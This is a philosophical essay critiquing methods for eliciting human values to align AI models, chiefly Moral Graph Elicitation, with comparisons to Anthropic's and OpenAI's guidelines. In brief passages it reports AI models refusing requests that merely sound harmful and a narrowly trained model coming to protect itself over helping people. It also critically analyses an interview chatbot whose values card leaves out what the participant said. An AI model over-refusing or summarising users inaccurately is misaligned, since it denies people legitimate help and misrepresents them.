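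This helps explain how the honest friend might respond when Edelman offers her the benefits of honesty by magic. If she says she would accept, she regards honesty as a means to closeness. She may instead object that the offer makes no sense, because part of being close to someone is that they know the truth about her, and magic could supply only the feeling of closeness. That objection is good evidence that she regards honesty as part of closeness. An interviewer who recorded it as a failure to answer would miss that evidence.

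But Moore added that a part may have no value of its own, as with the golfer who dreads putting. The friend might regard painful confessions as an unavoidable part of closeness and wish it didn't include them. To find out, the interviewer would have to ask whether she minds that friendship involves them.

John Dewey objected to fixing an end and then looking for means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he retold Charles Lamb's story about the discovery of roast pork, in which a house burns down with pigs inside and the villagers, after tasting the meat, burn more houses to get more. They are absurd because they prize the pork without considering what they destroy to get it. Dewey thought that sensible people revise their ends as they learn what the means involve, and that any end they reach becomes a condition of what they do next.

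A man takes up running in January to lose weight. By December he has a regular route and friends at the running club, and he wants something different from an evening run. If we asked him whether he would stop running if a pill kept him thin, he might say yes in January but no in December. When we ask this, we assume that his end stays the same while we change the means, but by December running has become part of his end.

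So an answer to the instrumental test holds only for a certain time, which is a problem for anyone who treats a values card as a permanent record. Dewey's argument doesn't show that means and ends don't differ at that time. In December, for example, the man would still gladly do without the bus ride to the park.

### Playing to win

C. Thi Nguyen describes people who deliberately reverse the usual order of means and ends. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), he distinguishes achievement players, who play because they value winning or what it brings, from striving players, who take on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. A striving player may refuse to study a strategy guide that would let her beat her husband every time, even though she tries her hardest to beat him whenever they play.

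Nguyen defends the idea that people can really want to win for the sake of something else, using games such as Twister. Players contort themselves over a plastic mat, and the best moment comes when they collapse. Collapsing is funny only if they were trying to stay up. So they have to want to stay up for as long as the game lasts, even though they started playing because they hoped to fall over.

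A striving player would be annoyed if her chess opponent resigned at once to please her, whereas an achievement player who needed the rating points might be delighted. But if an interviewer interrupted the striving player mid-game and asked why she was watching her opponent's bishop, she would say that she wanted to win. She also keeps checking how well she is doing. Both match the driver's answers, and they suggest that she cares about a result and would be happy to get it some other way. The question about guaranteed results separates the two players well, as long as the interviewer asks it about the game and not about a single move.

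Trying to win is part of the struggle rather than a causal means to it, and the struggle may be splendid even if the player loses. The theory of terminal goals can represent this by giving utility to the struggle, but someone who watched only her moves would conclude that she valued winning.

### Seven cases

Edelman's test has four questions: why a person does an activity, whether she would carry on if the results were guaranteed, whether she would leave the activity to a clone, and where her attention goes. The answers below are invented but plausible, and the last column shows what the person seems to care about as an end.

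| Activity | Reasons | If the results were guaranteed | Leave it to a clone? | Attention | Cares about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving carefully | One: not crashing | She would stop | Yes | Partly on the danger of a crash | Staying alive |
| Honesty with friends | Many and unconnected | She would carry on | No | On being honest | Honesty, as part of friendship |
| Giving to famine relief | One: people will eat | She would stop, and be glad | Yes | Partly on whether the food arrives | The people who are hungry |
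| Playing chess to win | One: winning | She would want a real game | No | On the position and her chances | The struggle |
| Earning money | Many and unconnected | She would stop | Yes | Partly on her bank balance | Whatever the money is for |
| Caring for a parent | One: he is her father | She would still go | No | Partly on how he is | Her father, and being with him |
| Checking the cooker twelve times | None he believes | He would still check | No | On the checking | Nothing in the ritual |

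All four questions agree about the driver and the honest friend, but both are Edelman's own examples. The questions also agree about the donor, whose answers match the driver's in every column. This is correct about her giving, because she would say herself that she gives to get people fed. Edelman counts any policy that a person adopts merely to bring about a social change as instrumental, and her giving would probably qualify.

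The mistake is to infer from this what she values. She would be glad if hunger ended without her, as we should expect of someone who cares about the hungry for their own sake. We would have more reason to wonder about a donor who was disappointed, since she seems to have cared about being a giver. Yet the disappointed donor does better on the clone question, because she wants to do the giving herself, even though she cares less about the hungry.

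Money produces the opposite error. People want it for rent, independence, holidays and emergencies they can't yet imagine, so their reasons are as diffuse as the honest friend's and they can never finish listing them. The question about guaranteed results should correct this, but only if the interviewer guarantees every result. Edelman's version removes only the reasons the person has given. Suppose a woman says she wants money for her rent and her daughter's education, and the interviewer asks her to imagine that someone else will pay for both. She will still want money, because she has other uses for it, such as dental work, that she didn't mention. A better question is whether she would want money that she could never exchange for anything. Most people would say no, though Langton's miser would say yes.

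The man who checks his cooker accepts that it is off. A friend's guarantee makes no difference, he wouldn't trust a clone to check, and he thinks of nothing else while checking. He might stop if a pill relieved his dread, so his answer depends on whether we count the safe cooker or the relief as the result. Edelman's opening question, why it is wise to attend to this, rules the ritual out as a value, because the man would say that it isn't wise at all. To answer it he has to judge the activity, as Watson would have asked him to do, and the questions about guarantees and clones can't replace that judgement. The later definition of a value in Moral Graph Elicitation also excludes the ritual, because he doesn't see checking as part of living well.

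The daughter's case shows that a person can value both an activity and an outcome. She wouldn't send a clone to sit with her father for an ordinary evening. But if the clone were a surgeon who could save his life, she would surely send it, and we would think it strange if she insisted on going herself. We can infer from her refusal to delegate the ordinary visit that she values being with him, but not how much she values it compared with his recovery.

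### Activities and outcomes

The test seems to favour activities over outcomes. The questions about guarantees and clones both test whether a person wants to do something herself, so anyone who cares mainly about other people or the state of the world will tend to answer like the driver.

Edelman can reply that the interview needn't stop when an activity turns out to be a means. His early draft in Values-Based Data Science & Design describes Andrew, who is honest because he thinks dishonesty is undermining democracy. Andrew finds his honesty meaningful even though it has a focused purpose. Edelman suggests that the meaning comes from another of Andrew's policies, to grapple with the biggest problem he can see. He would check this by asking whether Andrew finds it just as meaningful to tackle problems that have nothing to do with honesty. Similarly, the donor may have a policy of noticing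 who is in need. If hunger ended, she might start to worry about malaria, and that policy would then pass the test even though her donations didn't.

This will often be the right description. But the donor might say that if hunger ended she would be delighted and go back to her garden. She has no general interest in problems, and she gave because she couldn't bear the thought of people starving. The interview would reveal no policy that survives the end of hunger, so its results would leave out something to which she may have given a tenth of her income for twenty years.

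A better reply is to apply the instrumental test to the result as well. Once the donor says that she gives so that people can eat, the interviewer can ask whether she would still want them to eat if nobody thanked her, she never heard about it and it did her no good. She would say yes, and the chain of reasons would stop there. Aristotle thought such chains must stop somewhere, because desire would otherwise be empty. As *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* points out, this doesn't prove that they all stop in the same place. The donor's chain can end with people no longer being hungry, and the honest friend's chain can end with a way of being with her friends.

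A values card cannot record this answer, just as it cannot record the litter-picker's love of her river. That omission is reasonable if the purpose of Moral Graph Elicitation is to gather guidance on how to choose in a certain kind of situation, not to list everything people care about. But anyone who read the cards as a complete list would underestimate how much people care about things they would happily leave to others.

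### When means and ends fuse

Psychologists have studied the related question of when people experience an activity as its own end. In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) propose that this happens when a person perceives the activity and its goal as fused, and that fusion is a matter of degree. They name four conditions that increase it: the person has repeatedly paired the activity with the goal, the link between them is unique, the two seem similar, and the goal follows immediately. When they fuse, the activity takes on the feelings attached to the goal, and the person is keener to do it. The paper is theoretical and draws its evidence from research on animal learning, the brain and social cognition.

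Fishbach and Woolley, in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, review experiments relevant to this question. The best known is a 1973 study by Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett with young children who already liked drawing. The researchers promised some of them a "Good Player Award", gave others the same award as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. Later, when no award was offered, the children who had drawn for the promised award spent about half as much of their free time drawing as the other two groups. Fishbach and Woolley explain that the award gave drawing a second purpose, which weakened the connection between drawing and self-expression.

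The method is close to the instrumental test. Researchers take away the reward and see whether people carry on, rather than relying on what people predict about themselves. But the results are easy to misread. Higgins and colleagues gave children a booklet that combined reading with colouring, and the children were highly engaged. When the researchers took away either activity, the children were less interested in the one that remained. This doesn't show that each had been only a means to the other. Timing also matters, since Goswami and Urminsky found that any drop in effort caused by an incentive was brief, apparently because people felt they had earned a break.

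Fusion theory also conflicts with one of Edelman's signs of a value. He expects people to give many unconnected reasons for a policy they value, whereas Kruglanski and colleagues predict that an activity feels most like an end when it has a unique link to one goal. Several findings support their prediction. Children aged three to five ate less of a food after adults told them it would help them read or count. Students ate almost 30 percent less of a turnip dish when its label advertised its health benefits than when the label described its flavour. Cadets at the US military academy at West Point who wanted both to develop themselves and to get a better job were less likely to graduate and become officers than those who wanted only to develop themselves.

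Not every extra reason has this effect. Paid firefighters who enjoyed the work and also wanted to help people signed up for more overtime than those who had only one of these motives. So the number of reasons someone has for doing a thing is a poor guide to whether they do it for its own sake. It may matter more whether the reasons fit together, as enjoying a rescue fits with wanting to help the person.

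People may also have little to say about the things they most clearly do for their own sake. Fishbach and Woolley remark that someone asked why she is taking a stroll can only answer that she wants to take one. An interviewer hoping for several reasons might conclude that she hadn't thought about it. If he pressed her for benefits, she might mention her blood pressure and start to sound like the driver.

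We also cannot assume that people know how they would feel if the results changed. In unpublished research by Woolley and Fishbach, online workers who were told that the next task would pay more expected to enjoy it less, presumably because they inferred that it was unpleasant, but they enjoyed it more than workers without the bonus. This finding concerns enjoyment, not what people think matters, but the instrumental test relies heavily on the same kind of prediction, often about situations much stranger than a pay rise.

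Experiencing an activity as an end is also different from valuing it. In a tile game that Melnikoff and colleagues designed, players found clicking more absorbing when it was more strongly associated with winning a bonus. Absorption in an activity therefore doesn't show that a person has stopped caring about the result. Fishbach and Woolley add that a gambler can experience the pursuit of wealth as an end, and that a patient can come to experience taking an opioid and feeling well as the same thing. Both may still think their lives would be better without the activity.

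Conversely, a person can give up a resolution and still hold the value behind it. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* examines a lack of intrinsic motivation as one reason people abandon their New Year's goals. A woman who gives up running by mid-February may have found it unrewarding but still value her health.

Repeated pairing is a particular problem for the claim that one thing is part of another. Someone who has almost always drunk wine with her oldest friend may feel that the wine is part of the friendship, just as the honest friend feels about honesty. An interviewer could ask whether their evenings without wine felt worse. If she remembers several good ones from when she was pregnant, the wine was probably only a habit. Remembered evenings are better evidence than an imagined one in which magic replaces the wine, because she doesn't have to guess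 how they would have felt.

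## Do rules and prohibitions count as values?

Someone asked about her values may answer with a rule, such as "never lie" or "always finish what you start". The interviewer in Moral Graph Elicitation treats a rule as a clue to a value, not as a value. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate the difference with a table of principles that might guide ChatGPT's reply to the Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The table lists "Pro-choice" and "Follow the word of the religious leader" as rules. The corresponding values are questions to ask about a possible reply, such as whether ChatGPT can encourage her to make her own choice without imposing another agenda, or whether it can help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience.

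Participants in the trial supplied all of these questions, but the table doesn't show that anyone who began with obedience to a religious leader ended up with the question about wise people. Such a person might object to the substitution, because a believer who obeys her priest doesn't usually regard him as one of several experienced people whose perspective might help.

Still, there are good reasons not to accept a rule as it stands. It doesn't show why a person follows it, and she may do so for approval or for results, which ACT's theorists call pliance and tracking. It may also give bad guidance in cases nobody foresaw. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that AI models rely too heavily on vague principles and so refuse requests that merely sound harmful. They also worry about manipulation. A person can pick up a rule from a rousing speech, but she can't easily pick up a value that way,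 because she learns what to attend to by living by the value regularly.

### "Never read your partner's messages"

Suppose a husband says, "Never read your partner's messages," and the chatbot asks what good thing the rule is there to enable.

He might answer that his wife would be furious if she caught him. If she could never find out, he would read them. The rule is a means of avoiding her anger, so the interviewer is right to discard it.

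He might instead say "trust". When asked what he looks for when he wants them to trust each other, he mentions chances to ask her directly about something that worries him, and times when she tells him things unprompted. This is more informative than the rule because it describes what he does as well as what he avoids. It also explains the exceptions, such as why he doesn't feel he has broken a rule when she is driving and he reads out a text at her request.

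But he might just say, "They're hers." The interviewer asks what good her privacy makes possible, and he obligingly suggests that she can talk freely to her friends. The interviewer then writes on his card that he looks for ways to help her talk freely. Yet he would leave her messages alone even if they were all shopping lists, and even if she would never know. He may well care about her friendships, but his first answer was about the messages being hers.

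The two records could lead to different conduct. Suppose the husband has a groundless suspicion that is spoiling the marriage, and a few minutes with his wife's phone would end it. If he only wants them to trust each other, he has some reason to look, though less if he thinks that trusting her partly consists in not looking. If the messages are simply hers, the benefit to the marriage doesn't give him permission to read them.

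The instrumental test would not exclude this version of the rule. Even if we guaranteed his wife's friendships, her trust and a happy marriage whatever he did, he would still leave the phone alone. The question about the clone hardly applies, since the rule gives him nothing to delegate, though he presumably wouldn't want a clone to read the messages either. The interviewer leaves his rule out of the record only because they assume that every rule exists to enable something.

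### Reasons that are not purposes

Robert Nozick denied this assumption about rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He distinguished the goal of minimising rights violations from what he called side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. Suppose the husband could expose two colleagues who spy on their wives' phones, but only by reading his own wife's messages. He should read them if his goal is to keep as many messages private as possible, but if her privacy is a side constraint, he may not, just as the man in the consequentialist's example may not neglect his friend's grave to get five others tended.

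Nozick saw that if violating rights is so bad, it can look irrational to refuse to violate one person's rights when that would prevent more violations. He answered, following Kant, that people are ends and not merely means, so nobody may use one person to benefit others without her consent. He left open whether a constraint could be violated to prevent a catastrophe.

A side constraint can therefore have a reason without having a purpose. The husband can explain that his wife's correspondence is not at his disposal, and Anderson would add that leaving it alone expresses respect for her. The chatbot would be more likely to get this explanation by asking what would be wrong with reading the messages. If it asks what the rule is there to enable, the husband has to reject the question, and few people would do that in a 15-minute online study.

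Joseph Raz's account of rules supports a different objection. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he defined an exclusionary reason as a reason not to act for certain other reasons. His example is Ann, who comes home exhausted and learns of an investment offer that expires at midnight. She turns it down without assessing it because she is too tired to trust her own judgement. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her opinion of the investment tonight, rather than a reason against the investment itself. Raz thought that binding rules generally work this way. A husband who knows that he becomes suspicious late at night might adopt his rule for much the same reason that Ann turns down the offer.

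Raz would accept that such a rule can serve a further good, because he thought that rules need a justification and often have one in saving people time or protecting them from mistakes. So the answer to the interviewer's question here is that the rule protects the marriage. But it does so only if the husband doesn't ask himself each night whether reading the messages would protect the marriage better. If his card lists only what is good for the marriage, anyone who follows it will ask the question that he adopted the rule to avoid.

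### Refusing to trade

In "Protected Values" (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied a kind of value that seems to work like a side constraint. A protected value is one that a person refuses to trade for other things, especially money. Someone might say that people should never cause the extinction of a species, however great the benefits. Baron and Spranca proposed that these values come from rules about actions rather than from beliefs about outcomes. This would explain why people who hold them often care little about quantity and may think that destroying one species is as wrong as destroying several. If they only wanted as many species as possible to survive, the number would matter.

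Asking for the underlying good could greatly change such a value. The person will probably name an outcome, such as a thriving forest, and it makes sense to ask how much forest she would give up for a new hospital, even though she had said she would not make that kind of exchange.

People lose nothing by refusing a trade in a questionnaire, though. Baron and Leshner reported in 2000 that people often relaxed their protected values when asked to think of counterexamples, or when a small risk of a minor harm could bring a large benefit. Some apparently absolute values may therefore be strong opinions that people haven't yet tested. The husband might discover an exception to his rule if his wife failed to come home and her tablet could show where she had gone. This wouldn't prove that the rule had been a means to her safety, because he may believe both that the messages are hers and that an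 emergency can override this.

Refusing every trade is also not enough to make a prohibition a value. The person in Watson's example who still recoils from divorce might refuse to divorce on any terms, although he no longer sees a justification for staying married. To tell the two refusals apart, the interviewer would have to ask each man whether, in a calm moment, he thinks breaking his rule would be wrong.

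### Options that never come up

Even if the interviewer accepts the husband's prohibition, it is hard to write on a values card. The lines on a card name things to look for, and many begin with words such as "opportunities" or "moments". The husband's card could list opportunities to read his wife's messages, which he then declines. A man who noticed every such opportunity would be keeping the rule, but his wife might reasonably worry that he was paying them so much attention. If the prohibition were more settled, he would see her phone light up and go on making dinner without considering whether to read the message.

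*If Veganism Is Not a Choice* describes vegans for whom eating animal products doesn't arise as an option when they decide what to eat. They could order a steak, but they don't choose against it, because that would involve considering it and then rejecting it. The paper draws on Iris Murdoch, who wrote that "I can only choose within the world I can see".

There is some experimental evidence that people do treat immoral options as unavailable, at least at first. Phillips and Cushman (2017) report three studies of this in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*. In a blog post, Phillips (2017) gives the example of Josh, whose car breaks down on the way to the airport. Participants judged whether it was possible for him to hail a taxi (ordinary), fix the car by banging on it (improbable), teleport (physically impossible), sneak onto public transport (immoral) or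 sell the car for a ride (irrational). The stories included 144 options in all. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, while the others had time to reflect.

In *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips (2017) reports that participants in a hurry called immoral and irrational options impossible almost 40% of the time, but rarely did so after reflection. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives different figures for immoral actions alone, a quarter with time to reflect and as many as half without. Time pressure hardly changed answers about ordinary options, and its effect was weaker for irrational options than for immoral ones. Phillips and Cushman found something similar when they asked what a person "could", "might" or "may" do.

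Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the main effect and found that it varied with how immoral the act was. They also expected the effect to change in stories about war, where people regard killing combatants as permissible, but it didn't change in the way they predicted. This is a reason for caution about claiming that quick answers follow the rules people accept for a particular situation.

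These experiments fit the idea that a prohibition can keep an option out of consideration, but they don't test it directly. The researchers gave participants the options, so the results don't show whether anyone would have thought of sneaking onto a bus unprompted. On either set of figures, participants in a hurry still called immoral options possible at least half the time. The questions were also about what Josh could do, not about rules the participants lived by. And since people in a hurry dismissed foolish options too, quickly dismissing an option is weak evidence of a value.

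It is also unclear what people mean when they call an action "impossible" in a hurry. In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, a follow-up with 240 actions, researchers asked five moral questions, including whether an action was acceptable and whether someone should do it. For immoral actions, the average correlation between answers to different questions was 0.83 when people had to hurry and 0.23 when they had time. People in a hurry were also more likely to call improbable and irrational actions impermissible. The researchers conclude that quick moral judgements draw on a default sense of what is possible. But the same pattern could also appear if people in a hurry said "no" to anything that seemed a bad idea, whatever the question.

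A values card could be adapted to include prohibitions. Klingefjord and colleagues base their account on theories that describe choice as a series of small decisions, each accepting or excluding an option, so a card could have a line for what the person excludes. The husband's card might say that he doesn't open anything his wife hasn't shown him. Without that line, a chatbot using his card to advise another suspicious husband might suggest a quick look at his wife's phone to restore trust.

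### How AI researchers and developers divide them

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) keeps prohibitions by putting them in a separate category from values. It defines values as "intrinsic goods or ideals", duties as moral obligations that give people reasons to act whether or not they want to, and rights as entitlements that people hold against others. GPT-4 generated examples of all three for 31,000 human-written situations, and the researchers trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on the examples. On this scheme, the husband has a duty not to read the messages and his wife has a right to privacy, and neither the duty nor the right has to enable anything.

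Kaleido's categories overlap in practice. For driving at the maximum speed of the road, it listed "Rule-following" and "Law-abiding behavior" as values and "Duty to follow traffic laws" as a duty. (Klingefjord and colleagues give rule-following as an example of a motive too vague to guide a model.) For a driver who honks ten times at someone who cut him off, Kaleido produced a "Duty to express displeasure", which few people would recognise as a moral obligation. Three annotators all approved 91% of the items they checked in the training data, but they were judging relevance and quality, not whether GPT-4 had put each item in the right category.

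The duties were more varied than the values. The data contain about 98,000 values but only 4,200 different ones, so each appears about 23 times on average. Each of the 12,800 different duties appears fewer than 6 times on average. This may partly reflect GPT-4's wording, but it suggests that duties can be tied to a situation as closely as Klingefjord and colleagues want values to be.

Kaleido, however, scores each value, right and duty for relevance and for whether it supports or opposes the action. It treats a duty as one more consideration against reading the messages, not as a side constraint that rules the option out. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen et al., 2025) replaces fixed categories with free-text descriptions of a person's values.

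AI developers have to decide when a rule should override a model's judgement. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its model Claude should think and behave. In it, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does impose. One of its worries is that training a model to follow a narrow rule can teach it a lesson that goes beyond the rule. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping people.

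Anthropic makes an exception for a short list of "hard constraints", such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is not supposed to weigh these against other considerations, however persuasive the argument for crossing the line. They are also limits on Claude's own actions, not goals to promote, so the ban on helping to make such weapons doesn't require Claude to do whatever would prevent other people from making them. Nozick's side constraints have the same structure. But Anthropic's justification is closer to Raz's, since it is based on the harm that mistakes could do and the danger that someone could argue a model out of its better judgement.

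The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sorts instructions mainly by who can override them. Developers and users can't change "root" rules, but they can change many defaults. This classification doesn't separate values from rules, because a principle about honesty and a ban on some kind of content can have the same level of authority. OpenAI also asks its models to interpret the principles in light of its aim of benefiting humanity, but not to pursue that aim directly unless instructed to, so the aim helps a model understand a rule but doesn't replace it.

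Edelman and colleagues class the Model Spec as "values-as-text", the plain-text approach that they hope thick models of value will replace. They want designers to represent norms as well as values, and they give keeping promises and respecting boundaries as examples of norms. Their approach leaves more room for prohibitions than the interview in Moral Graph Elicitation does, but they define norms as shared rules or expectations, and the husband's rule need not be shared. He might keep it even if every other couple in town read each other's messages and his wife regularly read his.

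## Can slogans and abstract ideals be screened out?

The husband's rule applies to his own conduct, and he can follow it without wanting anyone else to. When asked for their values, people often offer slogans such as "Defund the Police" and "Abortion is murder", which are about how everyone should behave or how society should be arranged. Moral Graph Elicitation is meant to keep such slogans out of its results, partly because whoever wrote the catchiest ones could otherwise influence how an AI model behaves.

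### Statements that everyone can accept

Their case for a screen starts from a 2023 project in which the AI company Anthropic and a research organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on short statements on Pol.is and contributed 1,127 of their own (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The organisers cut these to 275 and turned the most widely accepted into a "constitution" of 75 principles. During training, a model compares two answers at a time and picks the one that better fits a given principle.

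Klingefjord and colleagues list six statements from this project, including "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun", and doubt that they are all values. Two people might both vote for doing the right thing when one wants the chatbot to help the Christian girl find a clinic and the other wants it to talk her out of going, so their agreement gives the chatbot no guidance.

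The list is slightly unfair to the project. It presents the six as shared values that the process surfaced, but Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the same work, gives one of them, "AI should not give advice", as an example of a statement that failed because too few people agreed with it. The organisers supplied another, about rectifying historical injustices, as one of 21 examples to get participants started, and tagged it as potentially controversial. Only one of the six, about staying unbiased and stating proven facts, clearly reached the final constitution, and it was reworded.

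The criticism still applies because parts of the final constitution are just as vague. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes instructions to choose the response with "the most good qualities", the "most worthwhile" response and the "most acceptable" one.

The organisers' selection rule helps to explain this. They divided participants into two groups by how they had voted, estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree with a statement, and multiplied the two figures. A statement needed a score of about 0.72, the result of roughly 85% agreement in each group. If 95% of one group agreed and only 60% of the other, it scored 0.57 and failed. This removed some political ideals, including a statement that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective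 welfare. But the rule favours statements that people can accept without agreeing on what they mean.

Vague principles may still have some effect. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, and the one trained on the public's principles gave less biased answers on all nine social dimensions they measured. We can't tell which principles made the difference, and they didn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which the moral graph is meant to help settle.

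### Social visions

In his 2021 draft, Edelman had already separated political ideals from the values he wanted to collect, which are what a person finds meaningful to live by. He sets aside one common use of the word "values", for what he calls a social vision, a view of what is right for everyone or for some group, such as how a father should behave or what a nation should be like.

The earlier draft in Values-Based Data Science & Design contrasts the slogan "Make America Great Again" with the remark that there is something meaningful about small-town community and that it is disappearing. Edelman expects people to argue less about the remark. He is probably right, and an interviewer would learn more from it. But someone who makes the remark may also want the government to save small towns, and people would argue about that.

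Edelman describes social visions as theoretical, untested and politically contested, and the policies people live by as concrete, tested and relatable. Andrew starts being honest to save democracy, then finds that honesty changes his relationships and his mood. After a while, the threat to democracy is no longer a strong reason for him to be honest. Edelman presents this as a move from a theoretical idea of honesty to a concrete experience of it.

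These contrasts don't always coincide. Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in 1838 and campaigned against it for decades. His vision of what was right for everyone was fiercely contested in politics, but he knew slavery from experience rather than theory. He would not have become wiser if the fate of people who were still enslaved had stopped being a strong reason for him to act.

Edelman does allow for "democratic values", by which he means sources of meaning that keep democratic institutions working. An election official who looks for mistakes in the count even when her own side is ahead seems to have one. A belief that more people should be allowed to vote is harder to count as one, since it isn't a way of doing anything in particular.

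### A definition and a rating

Klingefjord and colleagues call a belief or statement ideological if it "aims at justifying one social order or political arrangement over another". The chatbot treats both ideological statements and rules as clues to a value.

To study how well this worked, they had a language model rate each participant's first response from 1 to 5 for how ideologically motivated it was. The prompt gives three signs of an ideological response:

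- it echoes political slogans or talking points and ignores the specifics of the question
- it includes strong normative judgements about other people's lives
- it aims to persuade the reader.

None of these mentions a social order or a political arrangement, so the prompt measures something different from what the definition describes. Someone who urges a woman to leave her violent husband tonight is making a strong judgement about another person's life and trying to persuade her, but this need not be political. A calm and detailed case for hereditary monarchy would be ideological under the definition, yet it might show only the third sign.

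The second sign is especially awkward in the abortion scenario, where it is hard to give a definite answer without judging someone else's life.

### From "Do what Jesus would want" to a card

A participant in this scenario gave the response that the model rated most ideological. She wrote, "Do what Jesus would want you to do," and added that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder. Klingefjord and colleagues publish the whole interview that followed.

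The chatbot suggests that she values life as sacred and wants to act on religious teachings, and asks for a personal story about a decision based on these values. She instead cites the commandment against killing and says that God never exempted babies from it, even though people could already abort them in ancient times.

The chatbot tries again, asking about a difficult decision in which her faith guided her. She says that in college, when she was already a Christian, she once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. So her story is about a time when her faith would not have decided the matter.

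Next the chatbot asks what she pays attention to when she looks back. She says she notices how much has changed, since she has matured in her faith and is no longer pro-choice. The chatbot suggests that she values this maturing and asks what she attends to when she reflects like this. She says she thinks about how others would feel instead of only about herself. She also remembers how scared and worried she was, and says she did not fully consider the outcome of her actions.

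The chatbot treats all of this, including the fear, as what she attends to when she makes decisions. It asks whether these open up new possibilities and help her find the right path. She says they will if she remembers to look to the Bible. The chatbot then asks whether consulting the Bible makes her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she says yes to both.

The chatbot then produces a card called "Religious Adherence", summarized as saying that ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. Its four lines list what to attend to: situations where those beliefs guide the user's decisions; feelings of loyalty and blessing; actions that align with the beliefs; and consequences of not adhering to them.

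She replies, "Yes exactly," but only if the person is a Christian. She believes other religions are false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow theirs would violate her own faith. The chatbot says the card is specific to her and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. When it asks whether the card is accurate for her own conversations with ChatGPT, she answers, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanks her for submitting her value and leaves the card unchanged.

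### What the card keeps and loses

The chatbot was instructed to check that policies were not merely instrumental, but in this interview it never asks outright whether she would still consult the Bible if doing so had no benefits. The closest it comes is its questions about new possibilities and confidence, which invite her to name benefits. She would probably still consult the Bible without them, since she thinks it is true, but this is a guess.

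The line about consequences makes the missing question more important, because the employee whose boss fires people for imprecise speech also attends to consequences. If the participant obeys her religion because she fears punishment or her church's disapproval, an ACT therapist would call this pliance. But if she is thinking of a child's death, she may care about the child for its own sake. She mentioned neither punishment nor blessing, and the chatbot seems to have supplied the lines about consequences and loyalty.

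The card keeps her conviction that faith should guide a person's decisions. It drops the accusation of murder, the most divisive part of her answer, but it also drops everything she said about the baby. Her concern for how others would feel, the most personal thing she said, is missing too. "Life is sacred" can be a political slogan, but it can also express a kind of reverence, which Anderson would count as a way of valuing. The chatbot could have asked what she notices in a situation when she thinks of life as sacred.

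Because the card doesn't mention Christianity, it would have ChatGPT help a Muslim adhere to Islam, which she had refused to support. The chatbot told her the card would apply only to her, but that is hard to reconcile with the study's purpose, which was to gather values that could guide how a model responds to many people. She might well have rejected the card if she had known this.

Klingefjord and colleagues think that the card substantially reduces ideology and that the moral graph reduces it further. Her card is in a group about religion, where the winner is "Faith-anchored personal growth". This card has ChatGPT consider the person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Believers disagree about how far a person may rely on conscience where scripture or a church has already given an answer. A Christian who thinks God has forbidden abortion would not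 regard the winning card as a less ideological version of her own view, even though it sounds more moderate, and she might see it as a rival view.

Klingefjord and colleagues answer that people whose value lost endorsed the winner ahead of their own in 89% of cases, but that figure comes from the survey and measures whether people thought the positions were fair. A candidate can think an election was fair and still believe that she should have won. Klingefjord and colleagues also give no separate figure for participants whose first response was ideological.

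### Satisfied participants

The main evidence for the screen comes from comparing the ideology ratings with a survey taken after the interview. Klingefjord and colleagues sorted participants' first responses into not ideological, slightly ideological and very ideological, and looked at how each group answered the question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" They found no correlation, so people who began with slogans were about as satisfied as everyone else, even though strongly ideological people might have been expected to feel that the chatbot was trying to convert them.

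This suggests that people with strong political or religious views can go through the interview without feeling cheated. But Klingefjord and colleagues present it as evidence of robustness, which they define as how hard it is for a resourceful third party to influence the results, and nobody in the study tried to influence them. A direct test would be to show half the participants a persuasive campaign video before the interview and then compare their cards with the other half's. The researchers do limit their claim to well-meaning people who have picked up a slogan on an issue they haven't thought much about, and they leave deliberate manipulation for later work.

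Even the narrower result is hard to interpret. About nine in ten participants felt well represented, which left little variation for the ideology rating to explain. A language model did the rating, and the researchers report no check against human judgement. If its ratings were noisy, a real relationship would look weaker than it was.

A participant may also feel represented because her ideology is still on the card in gentler language. Someone who wants ChatGPT to follow Christian teaching could read "Religious Adherence" and think she had got her way. The researchers could have tested whether the interview removes ideology by rating the finished cards as well as the first responses. They could also have asked participants whether anything important was missing.

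### "Slavery is wrong"

A more basic objection is that the definition covers moral convictions most people would want to keep, as well as propaganda. "Slavery is wrong" and "Everyone deserves a vote" can both be used to justify one social order over another, so an interviewer who applies the definition would set them aside along with "Make America Great Again".

One could reply that the definition depends on the speaker's purpose. A historian who says slavery is wrong while describing a slave ship may not be defending any political arrangement. But then "Abortion is murder" isn't always ideological either, since a woman may say it to explain her own choice. An interviewer would have to know why the participant said it before deciding whether to set it aside.

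More recent work from the same designers makes the objection harder to dismiss. Edelman and colleagues criticise preference rankings for treating the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it as arbitrary, even though more general moral principles support the change. They clearly count abolition as moral progress, so they need some way to represent what people learned. Thick models of value might represent it as a norm, but the interview in Moral Graph Elicitation collects only values. Anthropic's vaguer constitution does include a principle against endorsing slavery.

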